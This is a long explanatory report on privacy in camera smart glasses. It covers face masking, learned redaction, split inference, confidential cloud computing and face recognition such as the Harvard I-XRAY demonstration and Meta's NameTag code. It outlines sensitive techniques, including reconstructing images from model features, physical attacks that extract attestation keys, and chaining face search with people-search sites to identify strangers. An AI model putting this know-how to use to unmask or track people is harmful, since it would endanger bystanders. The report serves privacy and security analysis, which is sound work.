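| Faces found per frame | Unmasked out of 720 | Chance of at least one miss in 30 frames |
|---|---|---|
| 93.8% | 45 | 85% |
| 95% | 36 | 79% |
| 99% | 7 | 26% |
| 99.8% | 1 or 2 | 6% |

To give someone a 95% chance of staying masked in all 30 frames, the detector would have to find 99.83% of faces. Someone who appears in a single picture has a 5% risk of being left unmasked with the 95% detector. Masking therefore works much better for an assistant that takes a picture on request than for one that films continuously.

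In practice, a detector's errors are not independent from frame to frame, because the conditions that cause an error in one frame usually persist into the next. A restaurant may be dim for a whole meal, and a friend walking beside the wearer may be half out of the picture for an hour. Consistent with this, EgoBlur missed faces far more often when they were cut off or badly lit.

Suppose the 720 person-images show 24 people in 30 frames each. If the misses are independent, about 19 of the 24 people have their face exposed at least once, typically in one or two frames. If the misses all fall on the same people, only about one person is exposed, but in every frame. In both cases, an average of 36 images are unmasked. Real systems fall between these two cases.

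Scattered misses are easier to repair. If the software finds a face in one frame and loses it in the next, it can track the face's position and keep the mask in place. Tracking can't help someone the detector never found. The misses that remain after tracking fall mostly on people in particular situations, such as those in dark rooms or at the edge of the picture, so an average miss rate understates how often these people are left unmasked.

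### Google's face redaction

On 12 November 2026, *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) announced face redaction for the glasses that Google has developed with Samsung. The glasses go on sale on 10 December. When the wearer uses the camera to ask Google's assistant Gemini a question, the system redacts the faces of nearby people before sending the picture, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. Photos and videos that the wearer saves are not redacted.

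According to *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026), Google also keeps these pictures out of the user's Gemini history and does not use them for AI training or ad targeting. These rules are stricter than Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini phone app.

The design protects bystanders from Google more than from the wearer. If a wearer asks Gemini about a market stall, Google should receive an image with the bystanders' faces covered, but a photo the wearer takes of the same stall still shows the faces, and the wearer can post it or upload it to another company's chatbot. The covert videos behind the 2026 backlash were the kind of recording that Google's system does not alter.

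Pogorelec cautions that the redaction is so far a design intention, and advises organisations to test it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. A useful test would count misses separately for dark rooms, turned heads and faces at the edge of the frame, and identify which device does the masking. Pogorelec says the glasses do it, which would strain a small battery during a long live session.

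### Learning what one wearer considers private

A face detector applies the same rule to everybody, but people disagree about what is private. Wang and Zhang asked ten people to wear Ray-Ban Meta glasses in daily life and record at least 30 one-minute clips each. The participants then reviewed their clips, marked the regions they wanted to hide and explained why.

Participants' reasons seldom depended on the type of object alone. Some wanted to hide the shipping labels on parcels, while others did not mind showing unopened packages. One was willing to show a pill bottle but not its label. Another asked to hide their hands while cracking their knuckles, which they considered a bad habit. Participants also noticed things on a later look that they had missed at first, so settings chosen on the first day would have been incomplete.

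The researchers built EgoVeil to learn such preferences. It works in five stages:

1. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions, typically about 16.
2. A vision-language model, which interprets pictures and writes text, describes what each region reveals without knowing the wearer's preferences. It might describe a partly readable shipping label with a name and address on a package near a front door.
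3. The system searches its memory of the wearer's past decisions and retrieves up to three about similar regions.
4. A language model gives one score to masking the region and another to keeping it visible, and the system chooses the higher.
5. If the two scores are too close, the system asks the wearer and stores the answer.

The fifth stage applies a simple rule, in which r is the score and δ is a threshold that the designers choose:

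ask the wearer if |r(mask) − r(keep)| ≤ δ

For each test, Wang and Zhang trained the scoring model on nine people and treated the tenth as a new user. The system processed the new user's clips in the order they were recorded. EgoVeil masked 84.4% of the regions that the wearers wanted hidden, compared with 7.9% for a vision-language model that chose the regions directly from the picture.

EgoVeil also masks too much. Its precision was 58%, so roughly four in ten of the regions it covered were ones the wearer would have left visible. Its headline balanced accuracy of 91.9% is higher because that measure gives equal weight to private regions and the far more numerous ordinary regions, most of which the system correctly left visible.

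The system's performance depends heavily on how long the person has used it. On the last fifth of each person's clips, it masked 92% of the private regions when it could use all the earlier decisions, but only 25% when it had no memory of the wearer. New owners would therefore get the worst protection in the first days, before they know what the system misses.

The tests also assumed that the wearer had confirmed every earlier decision, which no one would do in practice. When the system asked about only the 5% of decisions it was least sure of, about 40% of them would otherwise have been wrong, compared with 16% of decisions picked at random. But the researchers selected about 56 frames from each one-minute clip, and with 16 regions a frame, 5% of the decisions comes to as many as 45 questions per minute of video. The system would ask fewer because it tracks regions from frame to frame and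 reuses its decisions, but even a few questions a minute would be a nuisance.

Reusing decisions can also leave private content exposed. EgoVeil rechecks a tracked region every two seconds, so if a phone switches from a map to private messages, the messages can stay visible for up to two seconds. The researchers ran the system on recorded video because it needs too much computing power for live use. They suggest running it entirely on the device or with help from the cloud. Using the cloud would undermine the privacy protection if unmasked video had to be sent to the servers to determine what to mask.

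The memory is sensitive too, wherever the system keeps it, because it describes what the wearer most wants to hide.

EgoVeil mainly learns the wearer's preferences, so a wearer who does not mind filming strangers will train it to leave their faces visible. Systems that let bystanders signal a refusal address a different problem, and would have to overrule the wearer when the wearer and a bystander disagree.

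### Sending features instead of pictures

Masking changes the picture but still sends one. Split inference sends the partial results of the model's own calculations instead. A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns the numbers from the previous one into new numbers. A designer can cut the network between two layers and run the first part on the phone and the rest on a server:

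z = h(x) on the phone, then y = g(z) on the server

Here x is the picture, h is the first part of the network, g is the rest, and y is the answer. The phone sends only z, a long list of numbers known as intermediate features. Researchers first split networks this way to save time and energy. In 2017 the Neurosurgeon system chose the best place to split each network and reduced the phone's energy use by more than half on average, compared with running everything in the cloud.

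The features don't look like a picture, but they aren't necessarily anonymous, because the picture can be at least partly reconstructed from them. In 2016 Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox trained a second network to reverse the calculation. It recovered a picture's colours and rough outlines even from a network's late layers, and early layers retain much more detail. In 2019 Zecheng He, Tianwei Zhang and Ruby Lee showed that a malicious participant in split inference could accurately recover the input without access to the other participants' data or calculations.

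Glasses that overlay directions on a street can find their position by matching visual landmarks with a stored map. The map need not contain any photographs, but in 2019 Francesco Pittaluga and colleagues reconstructed recognisable images of rooms from such maps.

An attacker can learn things about a person without reconstructing the image. In 2020 Congzheng Song and Vitaly Shmatikov found that a network trained only to classify faces by gender also learned features that revealed race and identity. They concluded that this breaks the privacy protection provided by splitting a model.

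Engineers have tried several defences, and all of them reduce the information in the features:

- Cutting the network later removes more detail, but the phone has to do more of the work.
- Adding noise to the features makes them harder to reverse, but also harder for the server to use. A 2020 system called Shredder learned what noise to add. Across six networks, it cut the information that the features shared with the input by about three quarters and lost about 1.6% in accuracy.
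- Training the phone's part of the network to discard a particular attribute, such as gender, can hide that attribute. Song and Shmatikov found that for some tasks this cannot remove everything sensitive without harming the task itself.

Shredder loses little accuracy, but its networks had narrow tasks, such as sorting pictures into a fixed list of categories. A network that only recognises hand gestures can discard the faces in the background and still work. For an assistant that answers any question, no one can tell in advance which details to discard, because the wearer may ask about a label, a face or a screen.

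A provider that runs the second half of a general assistant doesn't need to reconstruct the picture to learn what it shows. That half is built to answer questions from the features, so the provider could ask it what the letter on the table says. Although split inference can hide a picture from an intruder who obtains the features but cannot reverse them, it gives little protection from the provider of an open-ended assistant.

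### What masked video still reveals

Masking every face leaves the rest of the scene visible. A friend may recognise a person from their clothes, build or walk, and pictures of someone with a masked face outside the same house at eight every morning can identify whoever lives there. Masking faces also leaves the sound unchanged, though Google says its microphones focus on the wearer's voice by default.

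Face masking does even less for the wearer, whose face rarely appears in the video. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models can infer about the wearer. They used 5,625 clips of skilled activities and 4,000 clips of people at home, in which other cameras had also filmed the wearer. Some models were ready-made, while others had extra training on labelled videos.

| What the model had to infer from first-person video | Best result | Result of guessing |
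|---|---|---|
| Gender | 73% | 61% |
| Race, in three groups | 72% | 54% |
| Age, in three groups | 81% | 79% |
| Another first-person clip by the same wearer | 81% | 0.6% |
| A clip from outside that shows the wearer | 50% | 0.6% |
| The same moment in an outside recording | 15% | 0.1% |

For gender, race and age, the last column gives the accuracy of always choosing the most common group, which is a fairer comparison than random guessing. By that standard, the age result is almost worthless, because most wearers were in one group. The results for gender and race are modest. The ability to match clips is much more worrying, because it would let someone link an anonymous video to other videos by the same person.

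In *EgoPrivacy*, ready-made models without extra training identified the wearer correctly in at most 8% of cases and the scene in at most 29%. Both figures are far below the 70–80% accuracy given in the paper's summary for identity, scene, gender and race. With training, the best model found the right scene 89% of the time. On the home videos, which it had not trained on, the best model matched 72% of clips to another by the same wearer. Some matches may depend on the room or the wearer's sleeves rather than on anything permanent about the person.

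Li and colleagues also gave the models a collection of third-person videos. The software searched these for people who resembled the wearer and combined what it inferred from them with its guess from the first-person video, which raised the best result for gender from 73% to 79%. The search found the right person only about half the time, but it still helped because over 80% of the people it ranked first shared the wearer's gender, race or age group.

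When the researchers examined which parts of the picture influenced one of the models, the wearer's hands stood out. Masking software could cover the hands as well, but that would hide what the wearer was doing, which a memory aid needs to record.

These findings matter most when footage leaves the wearer's account, for example in a leak or in a research collection that a company describes as anonymous. A provider usually already knows who the wearer is from the login.

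### Which requests fail after masking

Masking has little effect on the answer when the wearer's question is unrelated to the hidden region. If the question depends on that region, a larger model can't help, because the information is no longer in the picture.

| What the device hides | Requests that still work | Requests that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Translating a sign, choosing a recipe from ingredients | Telling a blind wearer whether a friend is smiling |
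| Screens | Finding the laptop | Explaining an error message |
| Labels and documents | Finding the pill bottle | Reading the dose |
| Whole rooms | Anything elsewhere | Any question in that room |

Wang and Zhang measured the loss in accuracy from masking with 150 questions about 50 videos, such as where the wearer had left a phone. One model answered 74 correctly from the original videos and 64 from the masked ones, and another answered 83 and 78. The measured loss was small, but the real loss is probably larger. Both models failed on roughly half the questions even with the original videos, so masking could remove the answers to those questions without changing the score. Also, only about 5% of the questions in the whole collection concerned people the wearer had dealt with, and the participants had chosen for themselves what to hide.

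A wearer who gets a useless answer because of masking may switch it off. A manufacturer could avoid this by letting the wearer uncover one region for one question. That would be reasonable for the wearer's own medicine, but with a stranger's face, the wearer would be giving permission on behalf of someone who doesn't know about the request.

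## Cloud servers designed so that the operator cannot read the data

Unlike masking, confidential computing gives the model the whole picture, but it is designed to hide that picture from the company that runs the server. If this works, the wearer gets the abilities of a large cloud model, and the provider learns little more than it would if the model ran on the phone.

Ordinary encryption cannot stop a cloud operator from reading the data, because the server has to decrypt a picture before the model can use it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the service of that name, gives examples of how personal data can then be exposed in a normal data centre. Engineers tracing a fault may log thousands of users' requests, or an administrator may copy personal data while backing up a failing server.

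In confidential computing, the processor encrypts the memory of the program that handles the request and stops everything else on the machine from reading it, including the operating system and its administrators. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a pair of camera glasses used such a service to translate a street sign. The details vary between companies, but the request would go roughly like this:

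1. The phone obtains an anonymous token, which proves that it belongs to a legitimate user without revealing which one.
2. It contacts the service through a relay that another company runs. The relay removes the phone's network address before passing the message on.
3. A server replies with a signed statement of the software it is running.
4. The phone checks the statement against a public log of approved software.
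5. The phone encrypts the picture and the question so that only the protected area can decrypt them.
6. The model runs inside the protected area, which encrypts the answer and returns it.
7. The server deletes the request and the answer.

The third and fourth steps are the remote attestation. In simplified form, the server's chip produces

S = Sign(m, p, n)

The measurement m is a short fingerprint of the software that changes if anyone alters the program. The phone will use the public key p to encrypt the picture, and only the protected area holds the matching private key. The phone has just chosen the random number n. It sends the picture only if the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, n matches the number it chose, and m appears in the log.

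Each check prevents a particular deception. Without n, the operator could reuse a statement from before it changed the software. Without p, it could attach a genuine statement to its own key and decrypt every picture. Without the log, it could use genuine hardware to run a program that secretly copies everything.

The checks confirm which software is running, but somebody still has to read that software to find out whether it is safe. They also don't cover the app on the phone, which could send a second copy of the picture to an ordinary server.

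### How Apple, Google and Meta do it

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for its devices, and originally ran it only on its own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced in June 2026 that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on hardware from Intel and NVIDIA. According to InfoQ (2026), Apple still decides which software its devices will trust there and continues to run its own servers in parallel.

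Google's paper *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes its service, and Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated in October 2026) describes Meta's. All three companies promise that their staff cannot read requests and that the servers do not keep them afterwards. They differ more in how much an outsider can check.

| | Apple | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Apple chips; also Intel and NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics chips |
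| Log of approved software | Apple publishes it | Google publishes it | Cloudflare, an outside company, maintains it |
| Open to inspection | Software of every production release, and some source code | Fingerprints of the software | Software, for eligible researchers |
| Closed | Most source code | The software itself, except to auditors | The models and their standing instructions |

Apple's arrangement gives outsiders the most ways to check it. Researchers can compare the published software with the fingerprints in the log and run a simulated server on a Mac. Apple's devices send data only to servers whose software is in the log, but Apple can take up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the software. Until then, outsiders can see that the software has changed but cannot examine the new version.

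Meta's log is a simple list, so its reliability depends on Cloudflare, whereas Apple's log has a structure that would reveal if an entry were removed. Meta also lets WhatsApp users export a report of what their phone sent to the service and which software processed it. The reports are off by default, and they don't cover data that the app might send elsewhere.

Google's service required users to trust its operator the most when it launched in November 2025. Google's phones check the first server they contact, which then checks the others, and Google's internal systems decide whether a server qualifies. At that point, Google planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. Researchers can make only limited use of a published fingerprint without the software to compare it with.

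Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the design. NCC Group (2025) reports that ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the project, including 15 person-days on a public summary. They reviewed the overall architecture but examined only selected components in detail. The audit is useful evidence about the system as it was that year, while attestation is supposed to give every phone fresh evidence for each connection.

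### What the operator still sees

Apple leaves some information about each request unencrypted so that the request can be sent to the right model, but says that this information does not identify the user or the device. The relay that forwards the request receives the phone's IP address but cannot decrypt the request. To link a user to a request, an attacker would have to break into both the relay and Apple's systems.

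Meta's protection is weaker for some features. Meta uses a relay while choosing a server, but later messages may bypass the relay and may show Meta the user's network address. Meta argues that nobody can steer a particular user to a compromised server, because it chooses the server without knowing who the user is. This protects the content of the request, but Meta may still learn that someone at that address used the service.

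NCC Group also found that under certain conditions an attacker could use timing to identify people behind Google's relay, according to The Hacker News (2025). Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users creates a lot of noise. That is more reassuring for a single question than for a live session, in which glasses might send a picture every second for half an hour, a much more recognisable pattern.

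Answers that need current information create a larger leak. When Meta's model needs to search the web, it writes a query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which forward it to a search engine. Meta limits these queries to 100 characters each and five per request, does not attach the user's identity, and lets users switch searching off. But a query like "sertraline 50 mg with ibuprofen" fits easily within 100 characters. If glasses used this service, a wearer could photograph two medicine bottles, and Meta would receive the names of the medicines without seeing the picture.

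### Whether any camera glasses use such a service

Probably none of the camera glasses on sale in early December 2026 send their pictures to a service of this kind.

Contractors in Nairobi reviewed footage from Meta's glasses that UploadVR traces to wearers' requests to the assistant. Meta evidently did not process those requests on servers designed to keep it from reading the data. No reviewer could have seen them if Meta had used Private Processing, which it built for WhatsApp tasks such as summarising unread messages. Meta writes that the platform could benefit other products, but it has not announced a version for the glasses' camera.

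Google is a more likely candidate. *Google and Samsung's smart glasses are here, and they're cheaper than Meta's* (Bonggolto, 2026) reported that preorders for its glasses opened on 12 November, ahead of their release in December. In July, eWeek's *Google’s Android XR Glasses Add Tamper Detection, but Key Privacy Questions Remain* noted that Google had not documented how it would divide the work among the glasses, the phone and the cloud.

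The privacy measures that Izadi announced in November include encryption, but ordinary cloud services encrypt data too, so encryption alone doesn't show that Google is unable to read the pictures. Google's promise not to train on them doesn't show this either, since a company needs to make that promise only if it could otherwise use the pictures. Google launched Private AI Compute with features for its Pixel phones, such as the Recorder app, according to The Decoder's *Google introduces Private AI Compute to protect user data during AI inference*. Google's paper mentions a user's surroundings as something an assistant should understand, so glasses would be a natural next step.

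Apple's Private Cloud Compute is the easiest of these services to inspect, but Apple sells no glasses. In July its glasses were still only reported plans, and Android Authority expected them to favour on-device processing. An iPhone owner can already import a photo from another company's glasses and ask Apple's AI about it, and Apple might send a difficult question to Private Cloud Compute. That takes more effort than speaking to the glasses, so few wearers are likely to do it regularly.

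### Software flaws and attacks on the hardware

A program can match its entry in the log and still contain mistakes. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes the security firm's review of Meta's service and the fixes that followed. The review found 28 issues, eight of which could have let an attacker get around the privacy guarantees. It shows that outside inspection works, but also that a well-funded company can make many mistakes when it builds such a system.

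The hardware also has weaknesses. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on protected areas in Intel and AMD processors. Each required physical access to the server and equipment costing about $50 to $1,000. The researchers showed that tampering with the connection to a server's memory could defeat the protection. In some cases they extracted the secret keys that sign attestation statements, which would let an attacker make an unprotected machine look genuine. They demonstrated the attacks on individual machines, not in the data centres of Apple, Google or Meta.

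Intel and AMD replied that they had not designed these protections to withstand physical attacks. That is a reasonable answer for a company that rents servers and trusts the operator's physical security. It is less reassuring for a wearer who wants protection from the operator, because the operator controls physical access to the servers. An operator that attacked its own servers would still be taking a considerable risk, since it would need the help of several employees and a leak would ruin a service whose main selling point is privacy.

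In one part of its paper, Meta treats physical attacks as a real threat and lists guards, encrypted memory and the relay among its defences. Elsewhere it excludes attacks that defeat attestation from its threat model because they "would require collusion with our hardware vendors". The 2025 attacks cast doubt on that reasoning, since the researchers obtained signing keys without a manufacturer's help.

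The companies can make a stolen key less useful. Meta lists the identities of its authorised machines among the records researchers can audit, which should make it harder to pass off another machine as one of its own. Apple keeps a permanent ledger of every machine its service uses in Google's data centres. For the components that could leak user data, it also requires evidence from at least two independent manufacturers, so a key stolen from one chip should not be enough. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer of 2026.

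Apple photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing each machine. An outside observer monitors the checks when the machine arrives. Apple has also commissioned independent audits of the system that prepares these servers for use.

Other weak points remain inside the machine. AMD does not claim to protect against some side-channel attacks, in which software elsewhere on a machine infers secrets from effects such as timing. Meta's current NVIDIA chips do not encrypt the link between them when several share a large model. To protect the data on that link, Meta relies partly on the link's speed and the lack of commercial equipment for tapping it. NVIDIA reports that Apple's service in Google's data centres uses the newer Blackwell chips, which can encrypt the link.

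### Why one broken server matters less

Apple also tries to limit the damage from a successful attack by encrypting each request for only a small group of servers, which are selected without information about who the user is. An attacker who breaks into one server therefore cannot direct a particular person's requests to it.

The expected number of requests that the attacker could read is

requests × (servers able to decrypt each request) × (broken servers ÷ all servers)

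In an invented example, a service has 10,000 servers, ten of which can decrypt any given request, and an attacker has broken into one server. The attacker could read an average of one request in a thousand. A wearer who asked fifty questions a day, each with one picture, would expose about 18 pictures a year, while glasses that sent one picture a second for ten hours a day would expose an average of 36 a day. In practice a live session would probably stay on one server, so the attacker would get either the whole session or nothing.

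The relay and the token hide who sent a picture, but the picture may show a name on an envelope or a face in a mirror, so an attacker who could not choose a victim in advance might still recognise one afterwards.

### What changes for the wearer and the bystander

The provider of a sealed service never has a readable copy of a wearer's pictures, so its staff cannot review them and it cannot train on them unless the wearer chooses to donate some.

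Police could not obtain a past request from a server that had deleted it. A government might order a company to run software that keeps copies, but phones that enforce the log would not send data to servers running it until the company had listed the software publicly. Researchers might then notice the new entry, but because of Apple's 90-day allowance, they might not immediately learn what the software did.

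Bystanders benefit too, since the provider's staff cannot browse pictures of them or combine pictures from many wearers. But the protection applies only to data sent to the service, so a man who films a woman in a shop still has the video.

A wearer could ask the assistant about a woman he has filmed. The provider can build refusals into a cloud service that processes data in a protected area it cannot read, and the wearer cannot replace the model there as he could on his own phone. Meta runs models that classify requests inside the protected area, and it has designed the system so that even the size of the traffic between the models does not reveal how they classified a request. The service could refuse to describe a stranger's body, but the company would not learn who had asked and could not close the account of someone who kept trying.

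## Face recognition in glasses, on the device and through the cloud

Face recognition software tests whether two pictures show the same person. In camera glasses, it could tell the wearer the name of the person in front of them. Meta has not released such a feature, but it built much of one into the app for its glasses. Two students had already shown in 2024 that a wearer could identify strangers by combining commercially available services.

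### Detection, matching and search

People use "face recognition" for several different operations. One is detection, which finds a face in a picture without establishing whose it is. Masking software needs only detection. Meta's software detects faces to cover them with a circle before storing some images, according to PPC Land, and Hamburg's investigators distinguished this from identifying anyone.

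To match a face with a known person, the software first crops it out of the picture. A neural network then converts the crop into a face embedding, a list of perhaps 512 numbers. Engineers train the network on many pictures of many people, until it produces similar lists for two pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people. A single number in the list usually has no plain meaning, such as the width of the nose. The software compares two embeddings, a and b, by calculating their similarity:

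s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The software computes a · b by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the two lists, |a| and |b|, keeps the similarity between −1 and 1. The software reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold chosen by the designers. With a low threshold, it will recognise a friend even in a dim bar, but it will also mistake some strangers for friends. Raising the threshold enough prevents most of these mistakes, but the software will then often miss the friend.

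Engineers call the stored embeddings the gallery. A gallery of a few hundred people the wearer knows is enough to recognise contacts. If the gallery is instead built from pictures collected across the web, the wearer can use the same comparison method to learn a stranger's name.

### How the size of the gallery matters

Suppose each embedding takes up 512 bytes, and the software wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. If the person in view is not in the gallery, the average number of false matches per lookup is

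number of faces in the gallery × false match rate

| Gallery | Faces | Storage | False matches per lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wearer's contacts | 500 | 256 kilobytes | 0.0005 |
| Everyone at a large university | 20,000 | About 10 megabytes | 0.02 |
| A city | 1 million | 512 megabytes | 1 |
| Faces from across the web | 3 billion | About 1.5 terabytes | 3,000 |

The contacts' face embeddings would take up less space than a typical phone photo. Meta's software used longer embeddings of 2,048 numbers, according to EFF, but at four bytes per number, 500 of them would still need only about 4 megabytes. A phone can easily store them all and compare a new face with each one.

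Searching three billion faces is much harder. A few phones have room for the 1.5 terabytes of data, but reading through it at 4 gigabytes a second would take more than six minutes per lookup. Somebody would also have to collect the pictures and keep the collection up to date. Search services therefore run on servers, which can hold the data in memory and use an index to avoid comparing every face.

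A search of three billion faces would need a false match rate of about one in six trillion to produce as few false matches as a search of the contact list. Glasses often capture faces from the side or in poor light, so a threshold that strict would miss many correct matches. A service can avoid this problem by returning a ranked list of similar faces and letting the user choose among them.

Glasses that check every passerby against even a contact list will make mistakes. A wearer who passes 1,000 strangers a day would get a false match about every second day. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten to more than a hundred. If the strangers and the contacts all belonged to a group with a rate a hundred times higher, the same wearer would get about 50 false matches a day.

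The face galleries for the university and the city in the table would also fit on an ordinary phone. If an app recognises only contacts, that is because its developer has restricted the gallery, not because the phone lacks storage.

### The Harvard demonstration

In autumn 2024, Harvard students AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio demonstrated I-XRAY, a system that combined video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses with existing services. A face search engine found web pages with pictures of a similar face, a language model worked out a name from those pages, and people-search sites supplied details such as a home address and phone number. The students received the results on a phone. In their demonstration video, they identified classmates and strangers and greeted some of them as if they had met before.

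Nguyen and Ardayfio said they wanted to raise awareness. They withheld the code and explained how people could ask the search services to remove their data. A video of successful identifications is not a controlled test, so it does not reliably show how often the system failed or named the wrong person.

I-XRAY also shows why a large number of false matches does little to protect strangers. The search engine only has to put the right person near the top of its results, and the text around the pictures can then help to identify the right candidate.

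The glasses supplied only the video, and other companies' services did the rest. In 2013 Google refused to approve face recognition apps for Glass, but that policy would not have stopped a system like this, because the recognition did not run in an app on the glasses.

### Meta's NameTag

Meta used to recognise faces in photos posted on Facebook. It paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit over this, according to EFF. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (2026) reports that the company retired the technology in 2021 and brought face recognition back in 2024 to detect faces used in scam advertisements.

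In February 2026 the New York Times, citing internal documents, reported that Meta was developing face recognition for its glasses and might launch it that year. Meta called the feature Name Tag, or NameTag in the code. PetaPixel's *Meta Removes Facial Recognition Code from Ray-Ban Smart Glasses App* (2026) describes two versions that engineers reportedly considered. One would recognise only people already connected to the wearer on Meta's platforms, and the other could identify anyone with a public account on a service such as Instagram. A memo suggested launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to object would be busy with other concerns. More than 70 advocacy organisations urged Meta to drop the plan.

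On 4 June the magazine WIRED reported that Meta had already put much of the system into the companion app, which was installed on more than 50 million phones. On the same day a security researcher who publishes as Buchodi released an analysis of version 273.0.0.21 of the Android app. Buchodi described a complete but dormant system, according to Space Daily's *Meta's smart glasses companion app was downloaded more than 50 million times* (2026). The parts that the researchers and journalists found would have worked together roughly like this:

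1. One model detects the faces in a picture from the glasses.
2. Another model crops them.
3. A third model converts each crop into an embedding.
4. The app compares the embedding with a database on the phone and alerts the wearer if it finds a match.
5. If it finds no match, the app stores the cropped face and its embedding on the phone for later processing.

EFF examined the app without running it and confirmed that it contained the code. Another researcher added a face to the app's database by hand, and the glasses detected that face when it came into view. Engadget reports that earlier versions of the app also had a "Connections" menu that encouraged users to "remember the people you met".

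Meta first said it could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". Ryan Daniels of Meta told Engadget that the company was exploring such features and had shipped nothing to consumers. He added that "we are not building a central face database".

According to EFF, Meta released an update on 5 June that removed the models, the face databases and the alerts. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (2026) reports that a few fragments remained, including a link meant to open a recognised person's profile. PPC Land dates Meta's change to late June, but EFF and The Next Web had both described the removal by 9 June.

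Meta did not explain why it had removed the code. It also declined to say whether it had already created the database of face profiles that NameTag would use, how long the app would keep the faces of unrecognised people, and whether any of this data would reach its servers. The database matters even if all the matching happens on the phone, because if Meta built it from its users' profile pictures, it might have to compute the embeddings on its servers and send them to wearers' phones.

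Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, called the feature "purely exploratory" on 8 June and said Meta had made no final decision. Meta has also filed a patent for glasses that identify people nearby and record automatically, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta files patent for AI facial recognition glasses*. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the filing is weak evidence of a planned product.

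### Hamburg's empty tables

Hamburg's investigators found empty face tables on their test phone, including "face_group" and "face_low_confidence_pair". The names suggest software that groups pictures of the same person and keeps a list of uncertain matches. The authority wrote that it was surprised to find the tables, Nicolaus reports, but it found no evidence that the glasses were identifying anyone.

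These findings may seem to contradict what WIRED and EFF reported in June, and Meta's denial may seem to contradict both. But they answer different questions:

| Finding or statement | The question it answers |
|---|---|
| WIRED and EFF found the code | Did the app contain face recognition software? |
| A researcher added a face and got a match | Could the software recognise someone? |
| A researcher told WIRED that no part of it was running, as Engadget reports | Was it operating on customers' phones? |
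| Hamburg found empty tables | Had it stored any faces on the test phone? |
| Meta said the feature did not exist | Could customers use it? |

An app can contain working software that nobody has switched on. Its developers may create the tables in advance, but they stay empty until the software saves something in them. The researcher who got a match had to supply the face, so the tables would probably be empty on a phone where nobody had done this.

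Hamburg may also have examined a different version of the app. Its tests were under way in autumn 2025, and WIRED traced many of NameTag's components to January 2026. The investigators could therefore have seen the tables before Meta added the models. PPC Land similarly suggests that Hamburg tested one fixed version while the feature existed only briefly elsewhere.

EFF described the code as "present and active", which is harder to reconcile with the report that nothing was running. EFF probably meant that the software would work if someone triggered it, because it added that Meta had not yet made it available to consumers. Meta's denial is accurate only if a "feature" is something customers can use, and it was a poor answer to questions about software that Meta had already put on millions of phones.

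Hamburg's result is good evidence that face recognition was not operating on its test phone, but it doesn't show what a later version might do. Meta removed the system with a single update the day after WIRED's report and could restore it the same way.

### Help for some wearers, exposure for everyone else

A blind person often cannot tell who has entered a room until that person speaks. People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, see faces but have difficulty recognising them, sometimes even those of relatives. Glasses that quietly named a colleague would give both groups information that most people get at a glance. Sighted people recognise their friends without asking permission, so it is hard to argue that a blind person should always have to ask.

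Hamburg's authority accepted that a visually impaired wearer's need to find their way, identify objects and take part in social life could sometimes outweigh a bystander's objections, but only case by case, PPC Land reports. Blind people are already a substantial group of users, since Meta donated 15,000 pairs of its glasses to visually impaired adults in Ireland in July. Meta did not answer when WIRED asked whether NameTag was meant for blind or low-vision users. The benefit to these users is a good argument for some form of face recognition, but it doesn't show why Meta built NameTag.

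The case against face recognition in glasses is that it can remove the anonymity people usually have among strangers in public. A stranger who sees someone leave a clinic or join a demonstration normally cannot find out who they are. With a name, the stranger can find whatever else is available under it, which in the Harvard demonstration included home addresses. People cannot easily avoid this by being careful, since a friend or employer may have posted the picture that identifies them.

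Privacy advocates warned that NameTag could help stalkers and abusers identify strangers in public. A man attracted to a woman on a train could learn where she lives without speaking to her. Someone who has moved and changed their name to escape a violent partner could be at risk if an old photograph still links their face to their former identity.

A blind wearer mainly needs to recognise relatives, friends and colleagues, which takes only a few hundred face embeddings stored on a phone. The worst dangers to strangers come from galleries of millions or billions of faces. When a blind wearer wants a stranger's name, glasses can sometimes provide it without face recognition by reading a conference badge aloud. Limiting face recognition to people the wearer knows therefore looks like a reasonable compromise.

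### Whether opt-in or contacts-only limits are enough

Requiring the wearer to switch on face recognition does not protect anyone else in view. Limiting recognition to the wearer's contacts does more, because the software cannot name a person who is not in the gallery. But it still has to scan strangers' faces, because it must compute an embedding of each face and compare it with the gallery to tell whether the person is a contact. If a wearer passed 1,000 strangers and 20 contacts in a day, the glasses would scan 1,020 faces, about 98% of them strangers'.

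If the phone deletes each stranger's embedding within a second, the intrusion is slight. NameTag, however, was designed to keep the faces it did not recognise, along with their embeddings. Software like this could build a gallery of strangers. Even without their names, it could recognise a woman on her second visit to a café, and the wearer could add her name after hearing a friend say it. A rule that limits recognition to the wearer's contacts therefore gives little protection unless another rule covers what happens to everyone else's face.

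The definition of a contact also matters. Someone may have accepted a friend request years ago from a person they now avoid, and many stalkers are former partners, who are likely to have been contacts. A man following his former wife already knows what she looks like, so recognition on his own glasses would add less danger than it first appears. It could still pick her out of a crowd while he was looking elsewhere and keep a dated list of sightings. The risk would be much greater if their mutual friends' glasses shared sightings with him. A safe design would have to keep each wearer's matches on that wearer's device.

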